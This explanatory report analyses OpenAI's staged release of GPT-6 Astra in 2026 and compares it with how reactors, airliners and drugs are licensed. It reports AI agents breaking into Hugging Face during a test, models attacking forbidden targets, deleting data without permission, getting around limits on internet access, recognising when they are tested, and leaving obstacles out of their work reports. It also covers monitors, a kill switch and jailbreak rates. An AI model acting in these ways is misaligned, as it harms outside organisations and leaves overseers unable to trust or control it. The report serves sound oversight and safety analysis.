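OpenAI took its model GPT-6 Astra through these stages in August and September 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had tightened its rules for internal work. It then had to decide whether Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

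1. Research. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August.
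2. Internal use. Employees could use Astra as a coding agent only after it had passed a set of behaviour tests, and at first only under restrictions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).
3. Selected testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research tested how the model behaved. Four private companies tried to get around its safeguards.
4. General access. OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. General users could have it review code for security flaws but not create attacks, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains.
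5. Specialist access. The strongest cybersecurity features went first to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to offer them next to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the Critical finding. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

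OpenAI's stages mainly limited which capabilities people could use. A reactor start-up limits power and a drug trial limits the number of patients, so a common fault can harm few people at first. But OpenAI released Astra's ordinary abilities to the public within days. The stages therefore offered real protection against Astra's use in cyberattacks, but much less against everyday faults such as fabricated facts.

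### What the tests before release showed

OpenAI and AISI got different results when they tested whether Astra stays within its permitted limits. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face attack and placed a tempting but forbidden target beside each one. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden target in 56 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none.

AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when they more explicitly ruled out using it. A perfect score on OpenAI's test therefore did not carry over to a similar test with different details. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability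 across settings.

AISI's figures are also hard to interpret because Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced the model's actions. Apollo had only three days for its tests and found mentions of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of Astra's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

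OpenAI also replayed the last step of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a flag of the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. By the zero-failure bound, this supports a rate of less than one such flag in about 18,000 tasks. At that rate, a service handling 10 million similar tasks a day could still receive up to about 550 such flags daily.

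The replay used the work of OpenAI's own staff, much as developmental tests of military equipment often use expert operators. OpenAI therefore treats the result more as evidence about internal use than as a direct measure of safety for the public.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests showed that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, as Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model described its work to users.

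The decision shows that a developer's own review can stop a commercial product, even in a close race with a rival. But OpenAI gave only general reasons. The aviation rules for long flights on two engines set a numerical limit on engine shutdowns, and anyone can check an aircraft's record against it. OpenAI's standard for release is that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which gives outsiders no comparable number to check.

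On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that this model left obstacles out of its work reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In early tests it was also worse at resisting attempts to get around its rules, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals. The company set tighter default limits on cybersecurity help, which made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

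OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because its reporting to users was poor. GPT-6.2 Astra's reporting may have been better than that but still worse than GPT-6 Astra's. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The two released versions scored about the same on most tests of behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the level of challenge to rise. That is a judgement, but GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognising tests, which makes its scores harder to trust. Either way, a customer could not assume that a good record with GPT-6 Astra would carry over to its successor.

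### Tests that reached outside systems

The early stages of a licensed scale-up limit the harm a failure can do, but AI tests did not have this protection in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the systems of real organisations during evaluations.

Some AI tests are more dangerous than ordinary use because testers ask for harmful actions and switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial service at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the test had less protection than the product, whereas a reactor has more protection during start-up than in normal operation.

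OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic found evidence of breaches by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Other developers may therefore have had similar incidents that they have not yet looked for.

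OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, isolating its test systems more strictly, and monitoring every test and training run in which its most capable models use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the runs themselves.

These measures worked only partly when a model in training got around limits on its internet access in September. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed them on 1 October without a live internet connection, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In November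 OpenAI introduced a central control that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Cutting a model's internet access makes training safer but less like ordinary use, in which employees and customers give the model access to websites, files and messages. Some mistakes may therefore first appear after the research stage. OpenAI accepts this trade-off because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm.

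### The six conditions compared

The answers depend on how a developer distributes a model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run a copy.

| Condition | Licensed reactor, airliner or drug | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
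|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | Regulator reviews important changes | Developer can change it at any time | Users can change their own copies |
| Limited exposure | Regulator limits power, routes or patients | Developer chooses the limits and may lift them within days | No limit after release |
| Known operating conditions | Rules specify many of the conditions to test | Users choose the tasks | Users choose the tasks and can remove safeguards |
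| Independent failure reports | Operators and doctors report to the regulator | Mostly the developer's own monitoring | Nobody sees most of the use |
| Authority able to halt | Regulator, before and after approval | Developer, and in the EU also the European Commission | Authorities can stop further distribution by the developer |
| Ability to withdraw | Shutdown, grounding or recall | Developer can switch it off centrally | None for copies already downloaded |

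#### A design that keeps changing

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. A week later it added information to the system card about "dots", agents that run all the time on Astra and that OpenAI describes as "built to handle everything". It released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

Such a short product life leaves little time to measure how often rare failures happen. Suppose a service handles 10 million tasks a day and its developer wants to show that serious failures happen less than once in a billion tasks. That would take 3 billion tasks without a serious failure, or 300 days. At OpenAI's pace, the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

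Moving a chat model into an always-on agent changes its operating conditions but not the model itself. A model that behaves well while a person checks each answer has no record of running unattended for weeks. US airlines need new approval to fly the same twin-engine aircraft farther from an airport. No equivalent rule requires an AI developer to get approval before turning a chat model into an always-on agent.

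#### Growth within days

In theory, a developer could expand a model's use in proportion to its record, using the method that Bishop and colleagues devised for vehicle fleets. Suppose an assessor is 92 percent sure that Astra has no fault that could cause misbehaviour of the highest severity, and accepts a 5 percent chance of seeing any such misbehaviour in the next period. The 54,218 replayed tasks would then justify about 271,000 more, or five times as many. A service that handles 10 million tasks a day would reach that limit in 39 minutes.

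A careful expansion could still be quick. If the developer reviewed the record each time the total number of tasks had grown sixfold, three clean steps would bring the total to about 12 million, more than a full day's use. The service could then run at full scale for six days before the next review. Most of the delay would come from the time reviewers needed to find and investigate failures.

The prior is again the weak point, because an assessor could hardly justify 92 percent confidence in a new model with open-ended uses. The method also depends on the replayed tasks resembling the public's. Some kinds of harm also take weeks to appear.

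#### Users who look for failures

The statistical methods for reactors and vehicles mostly assume that dangerous situations arise by chance. Saboteurs do threaten reactors and aircraft, but guards and locked doors keep most people away from the controls. Every user of a public AI model can send it instructions, and some users search for ones that defeat its safeguards.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests for forbidden cybersecurity help in a set designed to defeat earlier models, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who found a reliable method could also publish it, creating a common-cause failure across every copy of the model.

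The calculation overstates the risk in some ways. The requests were deliberately difficult, repeated attempts are not independent, and OpenAI tested the model without the filters and account bans that protect the commercial service. The four private companies tested the model with its filters and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a successful attack. But a low failure rate among ordinary users doesn't show how often the model would fail when users try to make it fail.

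### Legal duties and voluntary limits

By late 2026 AI developers had some legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

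California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The Act defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent that breaks into a company during a test and steals data might not count as one.

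Neither law requires permission before release, which is the largest difference from reactors and airliners. Their makers have to convince a regulator before the public is exposed. The European Commission's powers resemble the American aviation regulator's power to ground aircraft already in service, but the Commission has much less experience using its powers.

OpenAI itself set the stages that Astra passed through. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI was rewriting this framework while it was assessing Astra, whereas an airline cannot revise the limit on engine shutdowns when its own engines approach it.

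A developer's voluntary promise can become enforceable, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its published framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets the Californian and European requirements and leaves the company's further practices in the Preparedness Framework. The decisions to pause training and to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra therefore seem to have depended largely on the company's own judgement.

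OpenAI has begun to borrow the safety case from licensed industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September the company called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). By November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

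### Where an AI pilot can be more informative

A pilot of a hosted model should in some ways be better evidence of commercial reliability than a prototype reactor is. All copies of a model have the same weights, so manufacturing differences cannot make later copies worse. The version of Astra that employees tested could also be the one that customers used, whereas Fort St. Vrain differed from its prototype, Peach Bottom, in size, fuel and bearings.

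A test result for one set-up of a model may not hold for another, even though the weights are identical, because people use a complete system that also includes instructions, tools, filters and a setting for how long the model reasons. OpenAI measured some of Astra's cybersecurity skills with the access that verified defenders get, and ran many of its behaviour tests without the commercial safeguards. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

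A developer can also record every request and response and replay them to test new monitoring, whereas reactor engineers cannot record every part of a core or rerun an old accident with a new alarm. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring running, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the original break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

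The replay is weaker evidence about future attacks because OpenAI built the monitors after studying this attack. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in September they took much longer to stop the run than to notice the problem. Even a complete log leaves out what happens after a conversation, such as whether a user followed a model's medical advice and became ill. Outsiders usually cannot see the log, so they rely on the developer to count failures.

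An AI model builds up experience quickly, which helps developers measure common failures. At 10 million tasks a day, a fault that affects one task in 100,000 would appear about 100 times on the first day, and the developer could correct it that week. A reactor fleet may need decades to accumulate that many events. But users suffer those 100 failures before the fault is corrected, and a fault whose harm takes a year to appear will be just as hard to find as slow corrosion in a reactor. Fast exposure produces useful evidence at low risk only if the developer limits use at first and each failure is minor.

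### Withdrawing a model

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than almost any physical product. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, and users did not have to return anything. After the 787 battery fires, Boeing's engineers had to modify every 787 before it could fly again. Raj reports that OpenAI already had a central way to take down its public models before it built the new control for research jobs.

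Withdrawing a model limits further harm but does not undo harm already done. If an attacker has used the model to find a flaw in a hospital's computers, the attacker keeps that knowledge after the model is gone. Before withdrawing a model, the developer also has to notice the problem, decide that it is serious, and accept the disruption to customers who depend on the model. The more that businesses build a model into their work, the harder it becomes to switch off without causing failures elsewhere.

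A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot withdraw the model. It can stop offering the download, but people who already have a copy can keep running it, share it, and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer also has no log of how those copies are used, so it learns about failures only when someone reports them.

A developer can still release weights in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published four versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and watched for misuse between releases. Each release gave some evidence about the next, but OpenAI could not take back the versions it had already published, so it could only decide whether to continue. A developer could instead offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. The service would reveal common faults, but its record would come from a model with filters, monitoring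 and account bans, which people running a downloaded copy would not have to keep.
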